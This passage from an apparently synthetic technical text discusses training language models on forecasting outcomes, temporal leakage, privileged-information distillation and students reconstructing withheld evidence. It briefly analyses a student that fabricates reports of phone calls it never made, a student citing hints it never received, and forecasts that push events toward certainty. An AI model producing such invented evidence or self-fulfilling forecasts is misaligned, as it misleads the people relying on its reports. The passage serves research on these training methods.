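The exact split between inherited and filtered errors no longer holds when the student is fine-tuned, because the network can develop new features during training and may become able to represent errors it could not represent at the start. Something like this may have happened to Burns and colleagues' student models, whose accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data. Results from frozen features, including those on movie reviews, are therefore weak evidence about a student whose weights are all trained. If the developer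 has removed v from the input, further training can recover it only to the extent that the remaining inputs predict it.

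## Training on outcomes unknown at prediction time

For a forecast, such as whether a factory will close by June, a cut-off date can separate the student's evidence from the supervisor's. The student reads only text from before that date, and the label, called an outcome label, records what happened afterwards.

In the notation used so far, X is the text from before the cut-off, S is everything people reported later, and Y is whether the event happened. If someone uses the later reports to label every event correctly, both error rates are zero, and a student that fits the labels perfectly gives each event its true chance, t. The developer still has to withhold S, because a student that could read the later reports would learn to look answers up, which it couldn't do for a factory whose outcome isn't known yet.

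### From frozen sources to a reward

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, describe the whole procedure:

1. Freeze the sources. They fix a cut-off date and keep only the news articles published before it, leaving out any with a missing or ambiguous date.
2. Write the question. An automated pipeline uses the frozen articles to write a yes/no question about an event that should be settled after the cut-off.
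3. Predict. The student reads text from before the cut-off, reasons in writing and ends with a probability.
4. Resolve. A separate language model with access to later news decides whether the event happened. It never sees the student's forecasts. Questions it cannot settle with high confidence drop out.
5. Reward. The student receives a score that depends on its probability and the outcome.

The student makes four attempts at each question. Training makes the reasoning behind the better-scoring attempts more likely and the reasoning behind the others less likely. Turtel and colleagues used events that had already happened so that they didn't have to wait for outcomes, but keeping those outcomes from the student then depends on how accurate the articles' dates are.

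### Why the true chance scores best

Suppose that, given everything in the frozen articles, the factory has a 70% chance of closing by June. The student answers with a probability p, and y is 1 if the factory closes and 0 if it doesn't. Two common scores are:

Brier score = (p − y)²

log score = y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)

A lower Brier score is better, so developers use its negative as the reward. A higher log score (closer to zero) is better. The table gives both for four possible forecasts:

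| Forecast | Brier if it closes | Brier if it stays open | Average Brier | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | −0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.29 | −1.39 |

The honest forecast has the best average on both. For any true chance t, the average Brier score works out as

(p − t)² + t(1 − t)

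The student cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals t. For the log score, setting the derivative t/p − (1 − t)/(1 − p) to zero also gives p = t. Scores with this property are strictly proper. Accuracy is not strictly proper, because it counts forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 as equally right when the factory closes.

A single outcome is a noisy training signal. If the factory closes, which happens 70% of the time, the forecast of 0.9 scores better than the honest forecast of 0.7. The honest forecast scores better only on average, so this kind of training needs many questions.

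Errors in the recorded outcomes change the best forecast. If 5% of outcomes are flipped at random, the best forecast for an event with true chance t becomes 0.05 + 0.9t, the same linear formula as for class-conditional noise. Events keep the same ranking, but the student's forecast should never be below 5%. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for events whose true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 5% of outcomes flipped, a forecaster that never goes below 9% or above 91% gets a better average log score than one that always reports the true chance.

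### What training on outcomes has achieved

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 14 billion parameters trained on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and 100,000 questions generated by software. On 1,265 later questions, the average of seven forecasts from the trained model had a Brier score of 0.190, where lower is better. The model scored 0.215 before this training, OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202, and the betting prices scored 0.151.

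A standard training algorithm divides each reward by the spread of rewards for that question, which shrinks the penalty for a rare but very confident mistake. Without extra safeguards, a model trained this way put 39% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%. When the researchers left out the division, only 8% were that extreme.

*Future-as-Label* used 5,120 training questions and a larger student, Qwen3-32B, with the log score as the reward. The table gives results on 293 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

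| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on outcomes | 0.179 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 |

This is a large improvement, but the starting point was poor, since always answering 50% scores 0.25. Some of the gain may come from learning how rarely such questions end in "yes". The comparison does not include a forecaster that gives the same low probability every time. If a fifth of the questions ended in "yes", always answering 20% would score 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and beat the trained model. Turtel and colleagues also have a commercial interest, because their company, Lightning Rod Labs, sells training data of this kind.

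*Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published by Thinking Machines, also reports gains. Jeen and Aitchison of Mantic, a forecasting company, trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions, and presented a version of the work at the ICML 2026 workshop *Forecasting as a New Frontier of Intelligence*. On a scale where 0 means always answering 50% and 100 means perfect foresight, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. Always answering 18.8%, the share of "yes" in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3, so the model learned more than a base rate. It gained 7 points when its input included research on each question, compared with 3 points without the research or Mantic's forecasting tools. Jeen and Aitchison also found the Brier score steadier than the log score as a reward, perhaps because the Brier score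 is bounded.

Their training questions, however, run from August 2024 to December 2025, while their test questions come from the second quarter of 2025. Later training questions, and the research that came with them, could have taught the model how some of the test events turned out. In the Polymarket study, by contrast, every test forecast is dated after the last training question resolved.

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by waiting for the outcomes. Each evening, the system gives the student up to 500 questions that should be settled the next day. The student searches the live web and makes its forecasts, and the following evening the system looks up the outcomes and calculates the rewards. Over eight days of training, three small open models generally improved in accuracy, Brier score and calibration. The student can search freely because nobody has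 published the answers yet. It can also find betting odds. The method works only for events that are settled quickly.

### Pages that contain later news

A developer who uses past events has to reconstruct what the student could have read at the time. Many forecasting studies have relied on search engines' date filters, which let users ask for pages from before a given date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested these filters on about 390 resolved questions. Google returned at least one page with major information from after the cut-off for 71% of the questions, and a page that gave the answer outright for 41%. DuckDuckGo was worse, at 81% and 55%. A language model did the scoring, but it agreed reasonably well with human annotators.

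The leaks came about in several ways. For a question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, the filter returned a database that first appeared in 2017 but listed launches up to 2023, and a 2016 article with a sidebar about a launch in December 2023. Another page was labeled as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A page can also leak by leaving something out. If a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran runs to 2025 and mentions no war, that is strong evidence that there was no war by 2024.

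El Lahib and colleagues then gave pages to gpt-oss-120b and asked it to forecast 93 events for which at least one page revealed the answer. Its Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages containing major leaks. That difference is larger than any gain from training reported above.

Removing leaky pages afterwards helps, but Paleka and colleagues point out that it also removes what those pages originally said. If an article first reported that a factory was safe from closure and its editors later added news that it had closed, deleting the article removes evidence that would have misled a forecaster who didn't know the outcome. The remaining pages make the closure look easier to predict than it was.

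The order of search results can also leak information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a December 2018 cutoff, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. They suspect that today's ranking software ranks old pages higher if they later became important.

Archives that nobody can edit are safer. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used articles from monthly news snapshots, dated at least a month before each question's resolution date. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) gave some models a tool for reading Wikipedia's revisions. The search tools in *AlphaBet* (2026) cover a fixed collection of dated articles and block any from after the forecast date. All of these approaches still have the ranking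 problem if a recent model chooses which old articles to show.

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) kept web search but passed every result through three filters, the last a language model that looks for leaks. On questions that were still in doubt at the cut-off, their trained student scored 0.254 (lower is better), just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256. Answering 50% to every question would have scored slightly better than either. The filters may have removed useful evidence along with the leaks, or the questions may have been too hard to forecast any better.

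### Outcomes the student already knows

Even a perfect archive does not control what the student model learned before the developer received the model. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives the example of a model that reads a 2021 statement by the US central bank. If its training text included news from 2022, the model can remember that inflation rose instead of inferring it from the statement. Training such a model on outcomes favours remembering, which is useless for predicting events that have not happened yet.

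*Future-as-Label* assumes that every training event took place after Qwen3's training text ended. But Chandak and colleagues report that Qwen3 has no official end date. When asked for one, the models most often give October 2023 or June 2024, and they usually treat questions about 2024 as questions about the future. The only firm limit is their release in April 2025. The training questions in *Future-as-Label* start in July 2024 and the test questions in February 2025, so the student's training text could have contained some of the answers. For this reason, Chandak and colleagues tested their own model on events from May to August 2025.

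Partial memories matter more than one might expect. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leak as a pull from the honest forecast toward the outcome:

p = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × y

Here w is 0 for no leak and 1 for complete recall. The leak lowers the honest forecast's Brier score by a fraction w(2 − w). Suppose the honest forecast gives a 0.3 probability that the factory will close, and it closes. The Brier score is then 0.49. With w at one half, the forecast rises to 0.65 and the Brier score falls to about 0.12, which is three quarters of the improvement that complete recall would give.

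Zhang and Stadie checked this by training two copies of an open model on the same articles, except that only one copy's articles stated the outcomes. One article per question lowered that copy's Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 articles lowered it by 0.063. The formula fitted fairly well except on the hardest questions, where it overestimated the effect.

Zhang and Stadie prove that comparing a model's scores on events before and after the end of its training text cannot distinguish such leaks from ordinary familiarity with recent affairs. Four of five leading models looked contaminated even on questions that had all resolved after their training ended. With better comparisons, Zhang and Stadie found one clear sign of leakage, at the documented end date of GPT-5.5's training text.

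Training on outcomes also teaches the student about the future. A student that learns who won a November election has an unfair advantage if a question about the primaries comes later in training. In the Polymarket study, the student saw each question only once, in date order, because on a second pass it "learns the future". Paleka and colleagues object that strict date order mostly teaches forecasting over short periods. Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between training in date order and in random order.

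### Questions that survive because of their answers

A question's presence in a dataset can reveal its answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine someone asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a developer collected resolved questions in 2025, this one could be included only if the answer was "no", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another had resolved early in this way. The remedy is to keep only questions that would have resolved by the collection date whatever the answer.

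Questions written from later news articles have a similar problem, because newspapers rarely report what didn't happen. One dataset includes a question about whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Nobody would have asked this beforehand, so the details suggest the answer. On multiple-choice questions from the same dataset, a small language model from 2021 picked the right one of four answers up to 80% of the time without reading any news. Chandak and colleagues also wrote questions from later articles, and over 40% of those they selected contained the answer. Training on the unfiltered questions made their model worse at forecasting.

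*Future-as-Label* avoids this by writing each question from articles that predate the outcome. But it discards questions that its resolver cannot settle, and *FutureWorld* drops about 36% of its questions because the answer isn't available the next evening. If a question's chance of being dropped depends only on its outcome, the student's probabilities will be off but will still rank the questions correctly, much as with class-conditional noise. The ranking can be wrong if that chance also depends on something the student sees.

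For example, suppose newspapers cover large factories so well that the resolver settles every question about them. For small factories, it confirms 90% of closures but only 30% of the cases where a factory stays open. Among questions about small factories with a 25% chance of closing, 0.25 × 0.9 = 22.5% are resolved as closures and 0.75 × 0.3 = 22.5% as non-closures. A student trained on the resolved questions will predict a 50% chance of closing for these factories, and will wrongly rank them as more likely to close than large factories with a 40% chance.

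### Mistakes about what happened

Turtel and colleagues acknowledge that their resolver makes errors but treat them as noise, because the resolver never sees the student's forecasts. The student therefore can't learn to persuade the resolver, but the resolver's errors can still depend on the student's input. If the resolver counts a factory as open whenever no news reports its closure, it will miss closures mostly at small factories, and the student can infer from the articles which factories are small.

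Resolution errors may be rare. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% when an AI search tool resolves questions. People also make mistakes when they settle markets, and Polymarket has repeatedly settled bets in ways that were wrong or disputed. An error rate of a few per cent does little damage to a student model that ranks events by probability, unless the errors are concentrated in one kind of event.

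Late reporting causes a different kind of error. If a factory closed in April and a newspaper reported it in June, a question dated to June may come with articles from May that already mention the closure. For their test questions, Chandak and colleagues had a model with web access look for the earliest date the answer was known. They skipped this step for their roughly 50,000 training questions because of the cost.

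### Forecasts that change the event

*Future-as-Label* describes outcomes as independent of the model. This is a safe assumption for past events, because nobody could have acted on forecasts made afterwards. It may fail once people use the student's forecasts. For example, if the student predicts that a factory will probably close, a bank might refuse the factory a loan, making the closure more likely.

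Suppose the factory's chance of closing is 0.2 + 0.6p when the published forecast is p. A forecast of 0.5 is right, since it leads to a 50% chance, and its average Brier score is 0.25. A forecast of 1 is wrong, since it leads to a chance of only 80%, but it gets a better average score of 0.2² + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.20. A forecast of 0 also scores 0.20. The Brier score is no longer proper here, and a student trained on such outcomes would learn to make forecasts that push events toward certainty. A developer can prevent this by training only on forecasts that nobody outside the project has read.

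### When the outcome is not the truth

An outcome is a correct label only if the question is about that outcome. Whether the factory closes is the right label for a forecast of closure, but it is only a proxy, as medical cost was for illness, if the developer wants to know whether the managers are competent. A well-run factory can close when demand collapses, so a student trained on closures to judge managers would learn to recognise declining industries.

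The wording of a question can leave a small, easily missed gap between the label and the truth. One ForecastBench question template, listed by Paleka and colleagues, asks whether, according to Wikipedia, a vaccine for some disease will exist by a certain date. The label is based on Wikipedia, which is usually but not always right about whether a vaccine exists.

Decisions are harder to label than forecasts, because the outcome shows only what followed the choice that someone made. If a mechanic replaces a part and the fault does not return, the part may have been the cause, or the fault may have stopped by itself. A randomised trial deals with this by including a group that did not get the treatment. The table compares several tasks:

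| What the student judges | Possible outcome label | How long it takes | How close it is to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a factory will close by June | The closure | Months | It is the truth |
| Whether a drug works | The result of a randomised trial | Years | Close for patients like those in the trial |
| Whether a repair fixed a machine | Whether the fault returns | Days to months | Good, unless the fault comes and goes |
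| Whether a software change is correct | Whether users report a bug | Weeks to years | Weak, since nobody may notice the bug |
| Whether a policy will pay off in thirty years | The results in thirty years | Too long | Good, but too late for training |
| Whether an essay's argument is sound | None | – | – |

When outcomes take a long time to become known, a developer can train the student on questions that resolve quickly and hope the skill carries over. The questions in *FutureWorld* cover a single day, and those in *Future-as-Label* cover days to several weeks. Paleka and colleagues warn that success over short periods may not predict success over long ones.

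Many of the judgments that make weak-to-strong training necessary are about the present, such as whether a long program contains a hidden flaw or whether a model's answer is honest. Waiting helps with these only if someone eventually learns the truth. In ARC's camera example, someone could visit the room a week later and compare it with the picture. The visit gives a correct label unless whoever tampered with the camera can also deceive the visitor.

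## Giving the teacher evidence the student never sees

Using outcome labels is one of a wider family of methods in which the supervisor has evidence that the student never receives. Researchers usually call the supervisor a teacher and its extra evidence privileged information. The term first described an arrangement in which the learner itself has the extra evidence during training but not afterward, which helps it learn from fewer examples. Giving the evidence only to the teacher can remove errors from what the student learns, but it can also set the student a task it has no way to do.

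### Extra features during training

Vashist and Vapnik (2009) developed the original arrangement in *A new learning paradigm*. Each training example has extra features as well as the usual features and label. Gavrilov (2012) gives a medical example in *SVM+*. The task is to predict from a patient's current symptoms how a treatment will turn out in a year, and the extra features record how the symptoms developed over the first three months. A hospital has these records for past patients but not for one who has just arrived.

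The method, SVM+, builds on the support vector machine, a classifier that looks for a boundary between two classes. In a hard problem, some training examples fall on the wrong side of any boundary, and the classifier has to estimate how far wrong each one is. *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) explains that if someone supplied these amounts, the classifier's error would fall in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. A thousand examples could then give the accuracy that would otherwise require a million. Nobody can supply the amounts directly, but the extra features may help to predict them. For instance, a patient whose illness took a strange turn in the second month is probably a poor guide to where the boundary lies. SVM+ learns to predict the amounts while it learns the boundary, and the final rule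 uses only the ordinary features. *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information* (Pechyony and Vapnik, 2010) sets out conditions under which the faster rate holds.

*Transfer and Marginalize* (2022) applies the idea to label errors by giving the network the identity of each label's annotator as an extra feature in training. If one annotator answers at random, the network can attribute the odd labels to that person. Without this feature, it may learn to predict them from features of the input. In use, the model approximately averages over annotators. *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (2023) reports that the strongest methods of this kind make it possible to train larger models on noisier data. A developer could treat the fact-checker's labels the same way, by showing the student the outlet's name in training and averaging over outlets afterwards.

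Lopez-Paz and colleagues connected this work to distillation, in which a student learns from the probabilities that a trained teacher assigns. Their "generalized distillation" has three steps:

1. Train a teacher on the extra features and the labels.
2. Use the teacher to assign each training example a probability for each class.
3. Train a student on the ordinary features, with a mixture of the original labels and the teacher's probabilities as its target.

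Only the teacher now uses the extra features. Lopez-Paz and colleagues simulated four kinds of extra evidence, with 200 training examples and 50 ordinary features. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| What the teacher sees | Teacher | Student alone | Student with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each example's exact distance from the true boundary, when some labels are wrong | 96 | 88 | 95 |
| The student's features without the noise in them | 90 | 68 | 70 |
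| The three features that determine every label | 98 | 89 | 97 |
| Three features that determine the label, different for each example | 96 | 55 | 56 |

The teacher helped a lot when the student, once it had learned what to look for, could compute the teacher's evidence from its own input. The teacher made no significant difference when the student's features were noisy, because no teacher can show a student how to remove noise that the student cannot tell apart from the signal. In the last case, nothing in the student's input shows which three features matter for a given example.

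### The average over hidden evidence

Two cases can look identical to the student and different to the teacher. The student has to respond to both in the same way, so if the teacher's outputs differ, it cannot match them all. Under the usual training objective, its best response is the average of the teacher's outputs over everything it cannot see. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove this for a student that learns actions. Feng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *PAST*, prove it for a language model that learns which word to write next:

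average D(teacher, student) = average D(teacher, mean) + average D(mean, student)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and "mean" is the teacher's average output given what the student sees. The student cannot affect the first term. The second term is zero only when the student's output equals the mean.

For labels, the developer wants the student to learn the average. If t is the chance that a claim is true given its wording, the fact-checker passes it with probability 0.5 + 0.4t when it comes from a reputable outlet and 0.1 + 0.6t when it comes from an obscure one. A student that cannot tell the outlets apart learns the average of these two probabilities, which is the earlier formula, 0.3 + 0.5t. Because this increases with t, the student ranks claims correctly.

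Better evidence for the teacher then improves the labels without the student needing to see it. Suppose the checker makes a second phone call and ignores the outlet, which reduces the miss rate and the false-alarm rate to 10% each. The slope rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so the student needs about 60% fewer examples. Similarly, the radiologists' reports provided labels for the X-rays, but the image model never read them.

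### Actions and explanations

An average of good actions can be a bad action. Weihs and colleagues illustrate this with a game with four doors. The first door opens with a fixed code and always gives 1 point. In each round, one of the other three, chosen at random, gives 2 points, and the remaining two take away 2 points each. The teacher can see which door has the 2 points and opens it at once.

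The student sees no difference between these three doors. It learns the teacher's average behaviour, which is to open each a third of the time, and scores (2 − 2 − 2)/3 = −2/3 points per round. Without the teacher's knowledge, the best strategy is to enter the code for 1 point. The student cannot learn this by imitation, because the teacher never touches the first door. Weihs and colleagues use the term "imitation gap" for this difference between the teacher's behaviour and the student's. More demonstrations do not close the gap. Training on rewards afterwards is harder than starting afresh, because the student must first unlearn its habit and then find the code by chance.

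In another of their examples, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. The student can see only one step ahead, so it should walk to either end and turn back if the goal is not there. But the teacher never has to search, so its demonstrations don't show how, and imitating them teaches the student to step left or right at random until an end comes into view. If each end is ten steps away, this takes 81 steps on average, compared with nine for walking in one direction.

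Written answers have the same problem. Suppose the fact-checker explains each verdict with a sentence about the phone call. If a claim's wording implies a 60% chance that it is true, the checker passes it with probability 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. A student trained on the verdicts sensibly gives such claims a score of 0.6. A student trained to write the explanations has phoned nobody, but it writes "I phoned the source, who confirmed it" about 60% of the time and "I phoned the source, who denied it" the rest of the time. It never writes that the claim is uncertain, because the checker always had an answer after the call.

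### Language models as their own teachers

In 2026 this became a practical question for training language models to reason. On-policy self-distillation uses one model as both student and teacher. The student attempts a problem, and the method is called "on-policy" because it trains on the student's own attempts. The teacher is a copy of the student that also sees a worked solution or a hint. It reads the attempt and gives probabilities for each next token (a word or part of a word). Training then moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (2026) count more than two hundred works on the method and its offshoots.

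Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, report some of the clearest gains. They used successful action sequences from a much larger model, DeepSeek V3.1, as hints, because companies often hide their best models' reasoning and show only the actions. A hint could be the full sequence of tool calls, only the tools' names, or a summary that the trained model wrote for itself.

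In their main method, π-Distill, the same network acts as the teacher when its prompt contains a hint and as the student when it does not. The teacher earns a reward for completing the task and a penalty for straying from what the student would do. The student learns from the teacher's attempts. The table gives the percentage of tasks that an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, completed without hints:

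| Training | Travel planning | Retail customer service |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 3.4 |
| Rewards only | 27.5 | 23.9 |
| Imitation of the larger model's full reasoning, then rewards | 32.3 | 29.1 |
| Self-distillation with rewards | 37.5 | 27.3 |
| π-Distill, both roles trained equally | 41.1 | 30.6 |

With π-Distill, hints that initially moved the teacher further from the student generally produced worse students. Self-distillation tended to work best with the most informative hints, though not always. Penaloza and colleagues also noticed that the teacher and student diverged strongly on a few words that refer to the hint, such as "hint" itself. A student that learned to use those words would refer to a hint it never received. They penalized these words, but this made little difference to the scores.

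Feng and colleagues prove that even a perfect teacher can have nothing to teach the student. In their example, the task is to write a string of T bits that are all the same. The student picks each bit at random and succeeds with probability 2^(1−T), which for ten bits is 1 in 512. The teacher sees the student's finished attempt and writes its last bit at every position, so the teacher always succeeds.

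But the student has to choose each bit before the final bit exists. To the student, the teacher's choice is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, which matches what the student already does, so training changes nothing. A student that always wrote 0 would succeed every time without any extra evidence, but imitating the averaged teacher doesn't move the student toward that strategy. The proof shows that this can happen, but doesn't establish how often real tasks have this structure.

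Their method, PAST, also shows the teacher the student's complete attempt, and trains the teacher before it teaches. On successful attempts, the teacher learns to match the student. On failed ones, it learns to reach the right answer while staying close to what the student would write. With Qwen3-1.7B on three sets of competition mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 38.6% before training to 42.8% with ordinary self-distillation and 48.4% with PAST. Showing the teacher the attempt without first training the teacher added only 0.6 points to ordinary self-distillation, and training the teacher without showing it the attempt added 0.1. In a single run with a 4-billion-parameter model, the gain was less than one point.

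### How much the hidden solution contributes

A student that improves after self-distillation has not necessarily learned anything from the solution its teacher was given. Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, found no consistent benefit from giving the teacher the correct solution, across models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and across science and mathematics. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) describes such teachers as "thinking switches".

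Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, ran the most careful comparison. For each of 5,319 mathematics problems, they prepared six versions of the teacher's evidence, all containing the same answer and ranging from the answer alone to a full reasoning trace of several thousand tokens. In one control the teacher saw no solution, and in another it saw the answer to a different problem. During training, the students answered directly, while the teacher was in thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before it answers. The researchers then tested the students in thinking mode on 384 problems.

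Qwen3-1.7B gained 1.8 percentage points when its teacher saw no solution, 1.7 when the teacher saw a wrong answer, and 3.1 with the best version, a polished solution. The polished solution's 1.3-point advantage over no solution had a 95% interval of 0.2 to 2.4, but was no longer significant after correction for testing six versions. In a second model, SmolLM3-3B, the full trace added 2.0 points halfway through training, but by the end every student compared was worse than the untrained model. Much of the benefit to Qwen therefore came from the teacher's thinking mode, and only a little, if any, from the hidden solution.

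The same solutions turned gains into losses in both models when the students practised with long reasoning instead of short direct answers. Robert and Qader describe similar experiments by Kaur and colleagues, in which accuracy fell by up to 17% in relative terms across five thinking models. They also cite a study of Qwen3-8B in which the success rate on a single attempt rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the chance of at least one success in sixteen attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. The student had become more reliable on problems it could already solve but had lost some of its rarer solutions.

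Robert and Qader's explanation resembles the corridor. A teacher that has read the solution doesn't need words such as "wait" and "maybe", so it makes them less likely, and the student stops using them even though it still has to search for the answer. This is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues found evidence that it isn't the full explanation. The teacher made these words less likely both when training helped and when it hurt, and reducing the pressure against them barely changed how often students used them. Their long-reasoning students also received feedback on a smaller share of each attempt, so the harm may have other causes.

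### Answers compared with hints

The form of the extra evidence can matter more than its amount. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DOPD*, trained Qwen3-1.7B with the larger Qwen3-8B as its teacher and varied what the teacher saw. The scores are from C-Eval, a collection of Chinese exam questions, and LiveBench, a mixed benchmark:

| Extra evidence | C-Eval | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 59.5 | 36.7 |
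| Hints for each step, with the working | 63.1 | 38.9 |
| Hints for each step, without the working | 71.3 | 49.8 |
| Summarised hints | 65.8 | 43.6 |
| None | 63.0 | 39.4 |

Giving the teacher the final answer worked worse than giving it no extra evidence on both benchmarks, and on C-Eval it left the student below its untrained score of 60.4. A hint such as "first find the angle" describes a step the student could produce on its own. But a teacher given the answer 42 will favour 42 before anything in the student's attempt justifies it, so the student can only learn to guess.

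These scores come from Yu and colleagues' own training method, which tries to separate the teacher's ability from its extra information by also showing the hint to a copy of the student. If the teacher and the copy still disagree about a token, the hint cannot be the reason, so the disagreement probably reflects the teacher's greater ability. The method trains the student hardest on tokens that the teacher rates as more likely than the copy does. Ordinary distillation from the same teacher, without hints, scored 65.2 and 40.9, higher than the method scored when the hints included the working.

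Robert and Qader caution that when a model teaches itself, the final answer seems useless rather than harmful. They also report that a critique correcting only the wrong steps in the student's attempt gave a score 5.27 points higher than a reference solution did. Nearly all of this research uses models of a few billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen family, on tasks with checkable answers.

### Targets within the student's reach

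Robert and Qader conclude from this literature and earlier work on robots that privileged information helps only if the deployed student can reconstruct it. A self-driving car can learn from a teacher that sees an exact map of the surrounding traffic, because the car's camera shows the same traffic.

Labels from a fallible supervisor call for nearly the opposite, because the student should not be able to reconstruct the evidence behind the supervisor's mistakes. The rules differ because a student can turn a mixture of "true" and "false" labels into a probability, whereas a mixture of "he confirmed it" and "he denied it" does not indicate how likely the claim is.

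A developer who wants the student to act or explain therefore has to limit what the student imitates. Weihs and colleagues train an extra copy of the student to predict the teacher's action from what the student can see. The student imitates the teacher where the copy predicts confidently and correctly, and learns from rewards elsewhere. In the game with the doors, the copy cannot predict which of the three doors the teacher will open, so the student learns from the points and has a chance to discover the code.

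Another option is to use the extra evidence only to decide how much each training example counts, as SVM+ did. *Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning* (Li, Liang et al., 2026) measures how much easier each turn in a recorded task becomes for the untrained model when it sees a hint about the next action. Turns that become much easier get more weight in training, but the student never learns to imitate the output that the hint produced. Qwen3.5-4B trained this way solved 59 of 89 software problems, the same number as with ordinary fine-tuning, and kept more of its other abilities. A second model did slightly worse on the software problems than with ordinary fine-tuning.

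In the fact-checker example, the developer can keep the phone call out of the student's text altogether by training the student the way *Future-as-Label* trains forecasters, with the checker's verdict in place of the outcome. The student then has no examples of reported phone calls to copy, but the reward does not measure whether its reasoning is sound.

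## How a strong student can reconstruct what was withheld

A student may still guess the outlet from its house style after the developer deletes the outlet's name. How much this matters depends on how often the student guesses correctly.

Take a claim that, judging by its wording, has a 70% chance of being true and seems to come from an obscure outlet. The checker passes it with probability 0.52 if the outlet really is obscure and 0.78 if it is reputable. A second claim has a 30% chance of being true and seems to come from a reputable outlet. The checker passes it with probability 0.62 if the outlet is reputable and 0.28 if it is obscure. Let g be the share of outlets that the student guesses correctly, and assume for simplicity that it guesses equally well for both kinds of outlet and for true and false claims. A student that fits the labels perfectly then gives these scores:

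more likely claim: 0.52 × g + 0.78 × (1 − g)

less likely claim: 0.62 × g + 0.28 × (1 − g)

| Outlets guessed correctly | More likely claim, seemingly obscure | Less likely claim, seemingly reputable | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (pure chance) | 0.650 | 0.450 | kept |
| 70% | 0.598 | 0.518 | kept |
| 83% | 0.563 | 0.563 | tied |
| 90% | 0.546 | 0.586 | reversed |
| 100% | 0.520 | 0.620 | reversed |

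The closer together two claims are, the less accurate the guess has to be to reverse their order. If the two true chances lie equally far above and below one half, the order reverses when the gap between them is smaller than 1.2 × (g − 0.5). This affects gaps below 0.24 at 70% accuracy and below 0.48 at 90%. Claims more than 0.6 apart keep their order even when the guess is perfect.

A more capable student can therefore be less accurate. Suppose half of all claims have a 0.7 chance of being true and half have a 0.3 chance, regardless of outlet, and the developer uses the cut-off of 0.55 that would be correct without leakage. A student that guesses 70% of outlets correctly is right about 70% of claims, the most the wording allows. A student that guesses 90% of outlets correctly passes every claim that seems to come from a reputable outlet and rejects every claim that seems to come from an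 obscure one, so it is right only half the time. It also predicts the checker's labels better than the weaker student.

Greater ability can help too, because a student that is better at judging from the wording whether claims are true will see larger differences between them. The danger is that the student improves faster at recognising outlets than at recognising the truth. That seems likely for news, since an outlet's style shows throughout its writing and a false claim can read exactly like a true one.

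### Recovering what someone removed

Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020), in *We Can Detect Your Bias*, ran into this problem when training models to judge whether a news article leans left, centre or right. Their 34,737 articles came from 73 real outlets, and only about 3% leaned differently from their outlet, so a model could do well by recognising the outlet. They deleted the names of authors and outlets, but models could still learn each outlet's style, and they did badly on outlets that were missing from the training data. The paper also cites a study of propaganda detection in which this failure was worse for models with more powerful representations of text. These cases are extreme because the outlet nearly determined the label, whereas the fact-checker's labels depend much less on the outlet.

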